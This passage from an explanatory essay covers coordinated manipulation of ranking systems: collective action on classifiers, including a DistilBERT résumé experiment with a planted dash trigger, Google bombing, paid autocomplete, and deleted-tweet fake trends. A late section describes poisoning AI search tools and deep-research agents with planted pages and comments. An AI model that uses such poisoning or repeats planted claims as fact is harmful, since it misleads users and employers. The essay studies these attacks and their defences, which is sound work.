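With a perfect learner, ε is zero and the last term disappears. Among the data that carry the signal, the group supplies a weight of α, all with the target label. Everyone else supplies a weight of at most (1 − α)ξ and favours another label by at most Δ. The classifier picks whichever label is more common there, so the group fails only where ordinary users outweigh it. Success again depends on the group's share of the contested item, which here is the signal, so a group that invents its own signal has almost no opposition.

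Suppose a perfect learner trains on 25,000 résumés, the signal occurs naturally in one of every 1,000, and the gap Δ is 0.8. A group with 1% of the résumés, or 250, succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − 99 × 0.8 × 0.001, which is about 92%. Solving the formula for α gives an upper limit on the critical mass, the smallest group that reaches a chosen success rate. For a 90% success rate, the limit is 0.79% of the data, or about 200 résumés. If the signal occurs in only one of every 10,000 résumés, the limit for the same rate falls to about 20.

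The example assumes a perfect learner partly because later papers, including *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), write the terms in ε differently, but all the versions agree when ε is zero. The theorem guarantees success to a group of the size the formula requires, but a smaller group may still succeed. An operator can therefore use it to show that a system is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

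*Performative Prediction* applies the theorem to revenue. If the platform promotes whatever receives the target label, and promotion adds β to an item's revenue, the group's average revenue rises by at least S(α) × β, provided that the signal doesn't deter customers. The incentive to steer a model therefore grows with the influence of its predictions.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from freelancers on a large gig-work platform. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of the résumés to predict up to ten software and IT skills from each, and tested it on the rest. They repeated the training more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes. The signal was a small dash, a character that no résumé in the collection used, placed after every twentieth word.

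When the group could change both text and labels, it controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. The spacing of the dashes made little difference. Better-trained models were easier to steer, as the theory predicts, because a model that learns every real pattern in its data also learns the planted one.

A group that could not change labels needed many more people. In this version, the group added the dash only to résumés that already had the target label. The model began to include the target among its predicted skills once about 10% of those résumés had the dash. Because some labels were more common than others, that was about 1% of all the data when the target was database administrator, 2% for web developer and 5% for software developer. Even then, the group couldn't reliably make the target the model's top prediction. An operator who takes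 labels from a source that users do not control can therefore considerably raise the number of participants needed, but a group could still reach that number.

The experiment is good evidence about the learning step, but it doesn't test the rest of a real service, because the researchers edited a finished dataset and nobody screened the résumés. Deleting unused characters before training would have removed the dash. A rare but ordinary phrase would be much harder to remove, and the theorem applies to it equally well.

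### What raises or lowers the number

Real groups make mistakes, and Karan and colleagues tested the effect by repeating the résumé test with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong places. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and 10% of its members in error did better than a group with 0.5% of the data and 40% of its members in error. The larger group had more people following the instructions correctly (0.30% of the data, against 0.225%), so the faulty copies apparently lowered its success instead of just having no effect. In the paper's version of the theorem, faulty copies reduce success when they resemble the signal but point to another label.

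Rival groups can interfere with each other for the same reason. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound with a penalty that grows when other groups use the same signal for different targets. Groups with distinct signals need not interfere much, so an operator can't count on attackers cancelling each other out.

The number of participants needed also depends on the training method. Some methods give extra weight to examples that a model gets wrong, usually to improve its results for minorities. If a group supplies 1% of the data and its examples get five times the normal weight, its effective share is 5/(5 + 99), or 4.8%. Ben-Dov and colleagues found that small groups did better under such methods than under ordinary training, while large groups did worse. So a change meant to make a system fairer can also make it easier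 for a small group to steer.

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect each update and adds random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any individual. In experiments on several datasets, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found that this made groups less successful at steering the model. A large enough group can still succeed. The limit on each example resembles the limit on each rating in a mean, but the noise also makes the model less accurate and presumably weakens what it learns from honest people with unusual data.

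Having more users does not protect a platform. Gauthier and colleagues concluded that larger platforms may be more vulnerable, probably because the same fraction of users is more people, who can pool more data to plan with. For some attacks on language models, the fraction matters little because a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples is enough.

A group also has to recruit. Hardt and colleagues suppose that each person loses c by joining, and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is then worthwhile only if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). If c is a tenth of the value of complete success and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once success exceeds 20%. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, nobody acting in self-interest will join. Someone who controls a thousand Sybil accounts avoids this problem because they don't have to persuade anyone to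 join.

### Fans who reorder their playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied a case closer to what ordinary users could do. They took a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest the next songs for a playlist, and trained it on the million Spotify playlists. Simulated fans each added one new song to a playlist they already had. They coordinated only on which song to add and where to put it.

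The best position for a small group was directly after the least popular song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that song, so the model has little evidence about what should follow it, and one placement can outweigh the rest. With 200 playlists, or 0.02% of the total, the new song's share of recommendations was about 23 times its share of playlists. The same number of fans got nothing by placing the song at random or always in the same position. With 1,000 playlists, the ratio was about 3 for random placement and about 16 for careful placement.

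These multiples start from a very small base. Twenty-three times 0.02% is about 0.46%, so the song appeared in roughly one of every 220 lists of recommendations. That could matter to an unknown band, although few listeners would notice it. The fans also need to know which songs are rare, but public information is a good substitute for Spotify's data. A group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the full effect using play counts scraped from Spotify's website in 2024, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017.

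### Leverage or abuse

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They hold that users and firms want different things, and that users may legitimately arrange their own data to get what they want. The best argument for this position is the imbalance of power. A gig platform scores all its workers with one algorithm, and no single worker supplies enough data to change it. By coordinating, workers gain some of the leverage that a union gives them over wages. DoorDash drivers tried this in the #DeclineNow campaign, agreeing to refuse low-paid orders so that the app would offer higher pay. The refusals were real, and the drivers were entitled to make them.

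The Deezer model already favored a few artists before any fans intervened, with 10% of artists receiving 80% of the recommendations. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner limited each fan to one change per playlist so that the playlists stayed pleasant to listen to. The side effects were small. Even when fans altered more than 3% of playlists, the promoted song replaced one that the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of its recommendations, and no particular artist lost much.

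Platforms have a strong case for treating the same acts as abuse, because other people rely on the result. An employer who searches for a database administrator wants somebody who can run a database, but the résumé experiment succeeded when the model gave the label to any résumé with the dash in it, whatever the person's skills. Places at the top of a list are also limited, so an organised group takes them from outsiders who may be just as deserving. If the tactic becomes common, everybody has to join a group to keep their place, and the ranking measures organisation instead of quality. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner concede that popular artists, or one person with many playlists, could use their method too.

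Three tests could help to separate the cases. The first is whether anyone lies about who is taking part. Two hundred fans with one account each express a preference that two hundred people hold, while one fan with two hundred accounts only appears to. This test is the most useful to an operator, who can look for evidence of shared control without judging the participants' cause. It doesn't settle every case, because a record label could pay two hundred real people to add a song, and every account would be genuine.

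The second test is harm to third parties. It favours the playlist fans over the freelancers with the dash, because a listener can skip a song in seconds, while an employer may hire the wrong person. The drivers fall in between, since customers may pay more or wait longer for dinner.

The third consideration is openness. #DeclineNow could work in public, but the dash works only until the platform finds out about it. A campaign that would still work after being disclosed probably relies more on real choices than on a trick. But 4chan users posted their instructions for Tay publicly, so openness can't excuse the harm a campaign does.

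An operator could reasonably ban false identities, restrict campaigns that mislead people who depend on the result, and tolerate open campaigns by real users. Whatever the policy, the rule for combining input should limit how much any group can gain, because the operator will often misjudge who is behind a campaign.

### Removing the incentive to misreport

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that a designer generally cannot create a voting rule under which honesty is always each user's best choice. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one voter always decides the result, or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

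The theorem doesn't imply that such situations are common or easy to spot, and there are exceptions for narrower problems. If users are choosing a number and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own preference, using the median gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants a room at 22 degrees when the median vote is 20 gains nothing by voting for 30. If the system used the mean instead, the same exaggeration would help. But the median prevents this only if each person has one vote, because someone who can open ten more accounts can still move it.

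## Counting links as votes: Google bombing

Google's founders built their search engine to count each link on a web page as a vote for the page it led to. People who added links in the 1990s wanted to send readers somewhere useful. Unlike someone rating a café, they didn't know that they were contributing to a score.

In their 1998 paper describing Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page explained why they needed a signal such as links. Website owners could write whatever they liked about their own pages, and some companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Links are harder to fake because they come from other people. Most links were also genuine, because hardly anybody yet had a reason to add one to influence Google's rankings. That changed once website owners learned how Google used links.

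### PageRank and anchor text

Google gave every page a score called PageRank. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, the score of A is:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

C(T) is the number of links on page T, and Brin and Page usually set d to 0.85. Every page gets 0.15, plus 85% of what the pages linking to it pass on. A page with ten links passes on a tenth of its score through each. Since the scores depend on each other, the computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing much. Brin and Page describe a surfer who clicks links at random but sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. The more often this surfer would land on a page, the higher its PageRank.

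PageRank measures how important a page is, but not what it is about. Google judged the topic from the words on the page and from anchor text, the clickable words of a link. Most search engines credited anchor text only to the page that contained the link. Google also credited it to the page the link pointed to, because other people often describe a page better than its owner does, and because pictures and programs contain no text to search.

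A web of seven pages is enough to show the weakness. One is a mayor's official page, and another is a guide to fireworks, the only page that contains the phrase "damp squib" (a firework that fails to go off, and so a disappointment). A town directory links to the mayor's page, and a hobby site links to the guide. The other three pages are blogs that don't link to anything. No page links to the directory, the hobby site or the blogs, so each scores 0.15. The mayor's page and the guide each score 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.28. A search for "damp squib" finds only the guide.

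Now the three bloggers each add one link to the mayor's page, with "damp squib" as the clickable words. The mayor's score rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 4 × 0.15 = 0.66, and Google's index now lists the phrase as a description of the page. If the engine sorts matching pages by PageRank, the mayor comes first for a phrase that the page never uses. (Google's real ranking also considered details such as font size and how close together the words were.)

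Repeating the link doesn't help the bloggers, because each blog divides one score among all its links. Recruiting a popular blogger would help more. A blog with a score of 3 and a single link would add 2.55 to the mayor's score, 20 times as much as one of the obscure blogs.

### From "talentless hack" to "miserable failure"

According to Tatum's *Deconstructing Google bombs*, a search for "more evil than Satan" led to Microsoft's home page by 1999. The first organised campaign came in April 2001, when the columnist Adam Mathes asked his readers to link to his friend Andy Pressman's website with the words "talentless hack". He called the technique Google bombing. Byrne (2004) reports that Pressman's site reached first place within days and stayed there for at least eleven months.

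Almost nobody had used "talentless hack" as link text before, so nearly all the links that used it came from Mathes's readers. A campaign to rank for "Microsoft" would have had to compete with genuine links from all over the web, some of them on very popular pages. Rare phrases were very easy targets for the same reason as the song that hardly anyone has played. In summer 2005, Tatum had a class of undergraduates try Google bombing, and they got a library project ranked first for "issues that matter".

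Brin and Page complained in 1998 that a major search engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing little besides the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". Five years later, their own engine, Google, produced a similarly insulting result about Clinton's successor, George W. Bush. Dick Gephardt, a Democrat running for president, had called Bush a "miserable failure", and in late October 2003 the blogger George Johnston asked people to link those words to Bush's official biography. Snopes' *Miserable Failure* (2003) records that the biography ranked second for the phrase by the last week of November and first soon afterwards.

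Google did not object at first. Craig Silverstein, its director of technology, said that the prank hurt no users because it displaced no clearly legitimate site, and added, "We just reflect the opinion on the Web". ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure*, by the search journalist Danny Sullivan, disputed both claims. Sullivan estimated that the campaign used at most a few hundred links, too few to represent the opinion of the web. He also thought that Gephardt's campaign site deserved first place, since the slogan was his. That site fell from third to seventh in three weeks as Bush's supporters linked the same phrase to pages about Hillary Clinton, Jimmy Carter and Michael Moore.

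Tatum's later count supports Sullivan's estimate. In 2005, nearly two years after the campaign began, he found 2,690 links to the biography from about 1,000 domains. Government sites made up 43% of these domains. Blogs and personal pages made up another 43%, and most of them were taking part in the bomb, which puts the number of participating sites at around 400.

### Why Google waited, and why it acted

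Mayer (2005), in *Googlebombing 'failure'*, gave Google's official position that September. She said the company didn't condone the practice but was "reluctant to alter our results by hand", and that pranks did not affect the overall quality of search. Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A "Prank" And Not Web's Opinion, Says Google* noted that Google's wording had changed since 2003. It also pointed out that Google might ban a site for the same tactic if somebody had paid for the links. The explanation did not end the complaints, and Google began running an advertisement above the results to tell people why they looked politically slanted. AOL, which showed Google's results on its own site, removed the biography.

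In 2004, an antisemitic site ranked first in Google's results for the word "Jew". Thousands of people signed a petition to remove it, but Google refused. The blogger Daniel Sieradski then turned to Google bombing, the same technique that had produced other bad results. He asked people to link the word to Wikipedia's article, which took first place in about a month.

Google acted against Google bombs in January 2007. Moulton and Carattini (2007) wrote in the announcement, *A quick word about Googlebombs*, that there were fewer than a hundred well-known bombs, nearly all for phrases that few people searched for, so the problem had never been a priority. But more and more people assumed that the results were Google's own opinion, or that someone at Google had written them in. Matt Cutts, who ran the company's team against web spam, wrote in *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact* that the many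 emails blaming Google were reason enough to act.

Google still didn't edit the results by hand, because an algorithm handles far more cases and works in many languages. That is a good argument in general but a weak one for a hundred known phrases, which one employee could probably have fixed in a day. Precedent seems a better reason, because once Google had removed one result because people found it unfair, it would have had to explain every result it left alone.

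### What the fix did

After the change, a search for a bombed phrase usually returned articles about the prank instead of its target. Cutts later explained in *Detecting Googlebombs* that one part of the fix searched for bombs and another reduced their effect on search results. The second part ran all the time, but the first had to process Google's entire index, so Google ran it only five or six times in 2008. If those runs were evenly spaced, a new bomb would have lasted about a month on average before Google looked for it.

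Google never disclosed how the detector worked. Cutts defined a bomb as a campaign to push somebody else's site up for a query, which excludes people who promote their own pages. But links don't show whether the target's owner wanted them. Outsiders guessed that the detector looked for pages that many people linked to with a phrase the page did not contain. This can't be the whole rule. Commenters on Cutts's blog noticed that a search for "click here" still led to Adobe's download page, which did not contain those words, though thousands of websites had innocently used them to link to it.

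### The return of "failure"

The fix kept Bush's biography out of the results for "miserable failure", but not always out of the results for "failure" alone. Search Engine Land's *Obama Is “Failure” At Google & “Miserable Failure” At Yahoo*, also by Sullivan, reports that the White House page came back for "failure" in April 2007, three months after the fix, when the page briefly used the word in its own text. The page dropped out again when the word disappeared from it.

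By January 2009 the "failure" bomb was back, although the word was no longer on the target page. Cutts said the detector had run in December and had not flagged "failure", perhaps because the links on the web had changed. Apparently each run produced a new list, so a bomb that Google had already caught could go undetected in a later run. An operator can avoid this by keeping confirmed cases on the list until a person reviews them.

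Search Engine Land reported that in September 2006 White House staff moved Bush's biography and redirected its old address to a page for whoever was president. After Barack Obama took office, his staff redirected the old address to his own biography, so all the links meant for Bush now led there. On the morning of 23 January 2009, Obama's page ranked first on Google for "failure". It was gone by mid-afternoon, although the White House had changed nothing.

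Fox News' *Unlike Bush's Google Bomb, Google Quickly Defuses Obama's* complained that Google took more than three years to fix Bush's bomb but only hours to fix Obama's. Most of the difference arose because Google had no fix before 2007. But Cutts admitted that Google had run the detector again because people were talking about the Obama bomb. He said that Google would have changed nothing by hand if the detector had missed it, and pointed to the failed run in December as evidence. Even so, running the detector in response to press attention helps presidents sooner than people who get less coverage.

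The new run missed variants such as "white house failure", which one of Cutts's readers found still led to Obama's page. Years later Google began to show a panel of facts beside its results, and a search for "miserable failure" brought up the panel about Bush, as Barry Schwartz reported for Search Engine Land. Google had not extended its old defence from the list of results to the new panel.

### Nofollow, penalties and their abuse

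Most people who manipulate links do it to make money by promoting their own pages. Google's first public measure against them, in January 2005, was the nofollow tag, which a website owner adds to a link so that Google gives it no credit. Blogs could automatically add the tag to links in visitors' comments, which removed the reward for leaving spam there. But the tag works only if the page's owner cooperates, so it did not stop Google bombs, because the participants posted the links on their own blogs.

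It also did nothing about bought links, because their sellers don't want to mark them. Google punished the buyers instead. In February 2011 The New York Times asked Google about thousands of paid links to the retailer J.C. Penney, which had ranked first for searches such as "dresses" through the Christmas season. Google penalised the company, which fell from first to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" in about two hours. In April 2012 Google automated much of this work with an update called Penguin, which demoted sites with suspicious links pointing to them.

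Penalties created a new way to attack a rival. If bad links can lower a site's rank, anyone can buy some and point them at a competitor. Website owners call this negative SEO (SEO is search engine optimisation, the work of improving a site's rank). They were worried about it well before Penguin, and in 2009 two of Cutts's readers asked him how Google would recognise links that a competitor had planted. It is hard to tell how often it worked, because owners whose sites lose their place usually prefer to blame a rival.

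In October 2012 Google gave site owners a tool to disavow unwanted links. This shifted the work to the victims, who first had to notice the links. Penguin also ran only periodically, so sites that had cleaned up their links could not recover until the next run, and nearly two years passed between the runs of 2014 and 2016. From September 2016 Google ran Penguin continuously and had it ignore most bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to.

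Ignoring suspect votes is safer than penalizing the site they favor when an operator can't tell who cast them. Someone who buys fake links for their own site then wastes the money, and so does a rival who buys them to get the site penalized. Cheaters lose only the price of the links, though, so they can keep trying until some get through. A penalty deters them better, but an operator should reserve it for cases with evidence that the site's owner was responsible, such as payment records.

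### Clicks as a second vote

Google also uses searchers' clicks to rank results. Google vice president Pandu Nayak testified about this in 2023 in *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over the company's dominance in search. He described a system called Navboost, which records which results people click for each query and covers 13 months of clicks. Nayak said it was one of the important ranking signals. Google had long avoided publicly confirming that it used clicks this way.

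A few hundred bloggers have less influence over clicks than over links, because clicks come from people searching for the phrase, while links come from people who run websites. Counting clicks over 13 months also makes popular queries harder to manipulate. A query that draws 1,000 clicks a week collects about 56,000 in that time. If all clicks count equally, a group that adds another 1,000 in one week supplies less than 2% of the total. For a query with ten clicks a week, the same group would supply 64%.

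Google seems to limit the effect of large numbers of clicks in another way. Internal documentation that leaked in 2024 lists separate fields for "squashed" and "unsquashed" clicks, which suggests that each further click adds less than the one before. The documentation does not show how much weight either figure has in the ranking. Services that count searches, for example to produce search suggestions, face a similar problem.

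### Planted pages in AI answers

An AI search tool writes its answers from web pages it looks up, so someone who wants to change an answer may not need any links. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that the tools then repeated this to anyone who asked. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) adds that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's results repeated the claim in less than a day, and that only Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

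In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that his site gets little traffic. It didn't need much, because nobody else had written about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* found that Google's record of search interest in the subject was a flat line. Researchers call such a gap a data void. The rare phrase used in the 2001 Google bomb was a similar gap, but filling it took a group of bloggers, while Germain needed only one page in 2026.

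One joke on one topic is weak evidence of how often this works. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) tested this more systematically with 56 planted pages, each built around a different void, such as a new or outdated term, a conspiracy theory or a breaking news story. The researchers recorded ChatGPT's answers before publishing the pages so they could attribute later changes to them. They also took ten of the pages and removed features that might make a text look reliable to a language model, including an early summary, exact statistics and citations. When website owners add such features deliberately, they call it generative engine optimisation.

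An attacker can also use a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes how this works against AI agents that run many searches to write a report. The attacker searches for a topic in several ways, notes which public discussions keep turning up (a popular Reddit thread about cancelling a subscription, for example), and adds text there. Nofollow does not prevent this, because it stops a link in a comment from passing on credit but does not stop the agent from reading the comment.

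Screening pages for signs of spam will probably catch less than it used to. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026), a language model wrote about half of the false pages from scratch. The researchers made the rest by inserting a false claim into a real page and keeping its structure and style, so a filter that looks for unusual pages has little to detect.

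Some older defences still apply. Ranking by links and clicks still determines which pages many tools retrieve first, and it protects common questions because an unknown website has to compete with established ones. An operator can also restrict which publishers a tool may cite on sensitive subjects. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) treats the choice of publishers as part of a tool's exposure to attack and examines it for political questions in the United States and Japan. A strict list of permitted publishers would have kept Germain's page out, but it would also exclude the small websites that are often the only good source on an obscure subject.

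After Google's change in 2007, a search for "miserable failure" returned articles about the bomb instead of Bush's biography. AI search can use the same remedy. Once journalists had written about the hot dogs, a tool could find their articles and answer that the ranking was a hoax. This helps only with pranks that somebody has exposed. For the others, a tool can require independent sites to agree before it states a claim as fact, although one person can set up several sites as easily as several accounts. When it finds only one source, it can attribute the claim to that website. People who saw Bush's biography in 2003 could at least tell that the White House had written it, but Google repeated Germain's joke in its own words.

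## Measuring popularity from recent activity: search suggestions and trending lists

Links build up over years, but search suggestions and trending lists depend on what people did in recent weeks, hours or minutes. When someone starts typing in a search box, search suggestions show longer queries that other people have made. A trending list shows phrases that many people have just begun to post. Both features make a rise in activity widely visible, and the people who see it add searches and posts of their own.

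### How search suggestions reach the list

Google bases its search suggestions, which it calls autocomplete predictions, on real searches. They are common queries that match what the user has typed so far, but they also depend on the user's language, location and past searches, and on whether interest in a query is rising. Two people who type the same letters may therefore see different lists, and the most common query isn't always first. Google can also predict single words from patterns on web pages.

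Anyone can add to the record of past queries by searching, usually without an account. In *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), Wang, Mi and colleagues studied companies that sell places in search suggestion lists. A client chooses the words that people will type and the suggestion that should appear under them. Some sellers pay workers in many places to search by hand. A Chinese service, iXiala, supplied a script that made visitors' browsers send searches in the background, and the researchers found it on about 10,000 websites. Another service had its members run each other's searches in return for points. Limiting the number of searches per internet address does little against these methods, because each address sends only a few.

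The researchers bought this service for a phrase of their own and set up a website to count the workers' visits. The site received an average of 5.4 visits a day, from 102 different computers. Within a month, the phrase was first in the suggestion list. The site would have had roughly 160 visits by then, though the workers may have searched for the phrase more often than they clicked through to the site.

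One purchase isn't enough to tell how often the service succeeds, but the number is plausible for an obscure phrase. The manipulated suggestions that the team later found averaged 584 searches a month, or about 19 a day, and some of those were presumably fake. A few paid searches a day would be a large share of that total.

It is less clear whether buyers made money. Wang and colleagues estimated that 71.3% of searches led to a click and that a click was worth $0.23, so an average suggestion earned its buyer about $95 a month. American sellers charged between $370 a month and a fixed $2,500. At those prices most buyers would lose money, unless a customer was worth far more than the price of a click. The value of a customer may explain why loans had the highest share of manipulated suggestions, at 4.13%. Google had also banned advertisements for payday loans, so lenders could not buy the same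 visibility from Google.

### A detector that works without the logs

Outsiders can't inspect a search engine's logs to see who searched for what, so Wang and colleagues built Sacabuche, a detector that uses only the suggestions and the search results. The sellers' clients want an unfamiliar name to appear under a familiar phrase, and Sacabuche relies on the fact that the two usually don't fit together well.

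Sacabuche first compares each suggestion with the phrase that triggered it, without running any searches. It uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for words used in similar contexts, such as "casino" and "gambling". Known manipulated suggestions had an average similarity of 0.56 (1 means identical) to the trigger phrase, compared with 0.67 for legitimate ones.

Because that gap is small, the detector also picks out the word that fits worst and checks how rare the words are. People who typed "online backup free download" in May 2017 saw the suggestion "strongvault online backup free download", which promoted a program that installed adware. The two phrases share most of their words, so their overall similarity is high, but "strongvault" stands out. This step cut 114 million phrase-suggestion pairs to about one million.

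The detector then searches for the remaining pairs and compares the results with and without the suggestion. For example, Norton's backup software already appeared in the results for "online backup free download", but Strongvault was not in the top 100. Across the known cases, the overlap between the two lists of websites averaged 0.08 for manipulated suggestions and 0.33 for legitimate ones. The detector also checks how many pages the search engine finds and how popular the websites hosting them are. A query that many people really make usually has plenty of pages about it, and getting pages onto reputable websites is much harder than faking searches.

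In tests on 150 manipulated and 300 legitimate suggestions, Sacabuche caught 95.63% of the manipulated ones (its recall), and 96.23% of the suggestions it flagged were manipulated (its precision). Wang and colleagues then applied it to suggestions collected daily from February to May 2017. It classed 0.48% of Google's suggestions as manipulated, 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's. About one in six of the manipulated suggestions on Google ranked in the top three. Google's manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 for legitimate ones, so Google either was slow to remove them or did not notice them.

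Manipulated suggestions were far rarer in the collected data than in the test set, which usually lowers precision. But when Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 pairs from the collected data by hand, they put precision at 95.4%. They judged those pairs by much the same signs as the detector, such as an obscure product or results that did not fit the original phrase. A little-known product that people really did search for could also show these signs. They acknowledge that they could not verify the manipulation, so 0.48% is best read as the share of suggestions that closely resemble known cases.

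A seller could avoid detection by choosing a suggestion close in meaning to the original phrase and filling the first 20 results with suitable pages. This would cost more than fake searches and give the client a less distinctive advertisement.

### Google's rules and the suspicion of bias

Google's automated filters are meant to block search suggestions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that lead to such content. They are also meant to block suggestions supported by little reliable material, such as unconfirmed rumours after a news event. If the filters miss a suggestion that breaks the rules, staff remove it along with close variations. Users can report suggestions, and they can still search for any phrase that Google has removed from the list.

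Some rules apply only to autocomplete. Google does not allow suggestions that take a position for or against a politician or party, or that make claims about the integrity of an election. It also bans disparaging terms attached to named people, accusations of serious crimes without well-established evidence, and potentially dangerous health claims. Because these rules are mostly about harm, they would not obviously exclude an unknown backup program promoted with paid-for searches, so Google needs separate spam detection for cases like Strongvault.

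Filtering also creates suspicion, because outsiders can see that a phrase is missing but not why. In June 2016 Google suggested "lying ted", Donald Trump's nickname for Ted Cruz, to people who typed "lying". It did not suggest "crooked hillary" to people who typed "crooked", although people searched for the two nicknames about equally often. Many people concluded that Google was protecting Hillary Clinton. Search Engine Land's *Google says it’s not deliberately filtering “Crooked Hillary” suggested search*, by Danny Sullivan, reports that Google denied this and said its filters treated all candidates alike.

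Sullivan found evidence both for and against favouritism towards Clinton. Google's top suggestion for "crooked" was "crooked smile", even though "crooked hillary" had been the more popular search for over a month, so popularity did not explain the omission. But Google also did not suggest "chicken trump", which was even more popular. Bing suggested the insult to Clinton but not the one to Trump. Favouritism by Google therefore seems unlikely, but its first response was so vague that readers had little reason to believe its later denial.

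Google's current rule against taking political positions would exclude all three insults. A rule for a whole category is easier to defend than separate decisions, since critics can test it by typing the names of other politicians. The rule still affects candidates unequally if one attracts more insults than another, and someone has to decide whether a phrase is an insult or a fair description.

### Why trending lists count growth

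Twitter faced a similar accusation in 2010, when #wikileaks failed to trend during a week of heavy coverage. Users suspected censorship. Twitter replied that its list showed topics whose volume was rising sharply compared with an average day. People had already been discussing WikiLeaks a great deal, so the increase was too small for the topic to trend.

A list based on volume would hardly ever change. Suppose people post "good morning" 20,000 times every hour, and an earthquake raises mentions of a small town from 50 an hour to 2,000. The greeting would still rank far higher by volume, though it isn't news. A list based on growth would show the town's name instead.

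A simple growth score is (x + c) / (b + c), where x is the number of posts this hour, b is the usual number, and c is a constant that stops a phrase with almost no history from trending after three posts. With c = 100, the town scores 2,100 / 150 = 14, and "good morning" scores 1. (Twitter has never published its formula, and real ones are more complicated.)

Counting growth favours new phrases, which makes the list easier to manipulate. If a phrase needs a score of 10 to trend, a group promoting "good morning" would need 200,900 posts in an hour, while a group promoting a slogan nobody has used before would need 900. Rare phrases had the same advantage in Google bombing, but under a growth score a phrase loses that advantage once it becomes familiar. This is probably why advertisers on Turkish Twitter repeatedly promoted the same business under slightly different wording.

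### Trends made from deleted posts

Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2021), uncovered a large trade in fake trends on Turkish Twitter. They suspected that a website offering free followers was stealing accounts to create these trends, so they set up an account and gave the site the password. Over the next six months, the account posted and quickly deleted 563 tweets that the researchers had not written. The tweets contained phrases that were about to trend, surrounded by random dictionary words. One translates as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".

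In a typical attack, hundreds of accounts controlled by one operator each posted the same phrase once within a few minutes, then deleted the post, usually within ten minutes. Twitter updated its trending list every five minutes from recent posts, but the algorithm did not check whether those posts still existed. In 70.6% of the fake trends that the researchers timed, every attack tweet in their data had been deleted before the phrase reached the list. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a system relies on something that has changed since it was last checked.

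Because the attackers deleted their posts, readers who clicked on the trend found no gibberish to report, and the client's own posts could fill the empty page. Deletion also made the owners of stolen accounts less likely to notice the misuse. Of 1,031 accounts that the researchers examined, 486 appeared to belong to real people who were still using them, so Twitter could not ban these accounts without punishing the victims.

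To find more cases, the researchers used an archive of 1% of all tweets, which included notices of deletions. They labelled a sample of trends by hand and derived a rule from it. A trend counted as fake if the archive held at least four deleted tweets that mentioned it among random words (about 400 on all of Twitter), and if more than 45% of all the random-word tweets mentioning it had been deleted. In tests, the rule had no false positives and missed about 1% of the fake trends. It found 19,485 different fake phrases from June 2015 to September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them.

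The attacks were effective. Fake phrases typically reached the list about five minutes after the posts that promoted them, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. In at least 90.6% of cases, the attack had created the trend from scratch. Fake trends also stayed in the top ten longer, for a median of 105 minutes compared with 60, possibly because real users joined in, the attackers attacked again, or both. Most fake trends entered the list at night, when there were fewer genuine trends to compete with.

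Elmas and colleagues also recorded the lists every five minutes in the summer of 2019. On an average day, at least 47% of the phrases that reached Turkey's top five were fake, as were about 20% of those that reached the worldwide top ten. These figures count each phrase equally, however long it stayed on the list. They are minimum estimates because a 1% sample misses small attacks. However, they also come from an unusually busy period. The highest share in Turkey, 68.4%, came four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election.

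About a third of the fake phrases in 2019 were advertisements, mostly for betting websites, and another large group were appeals to the government for jobs or pardons. The same networks of accounts promoted rival political parties, which suggests that the operators sold the service to anyone who paid.

Some fake trends have started real arguments. In September 2018, attackers promoted a hashtag meaning "Syrians Get Out", which drew a large and mostly negative reaction. Several academic studies then treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public opinion, because the tweets that had made it trend no longer existed. In most cases, though, the extra attention from trending is probably small. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) cites a causal estimate by Schlessinger and colleagues that appearing on the trending list adds a statistically significant but modest number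 of posts.

### Removing accounts without fixing the flaw

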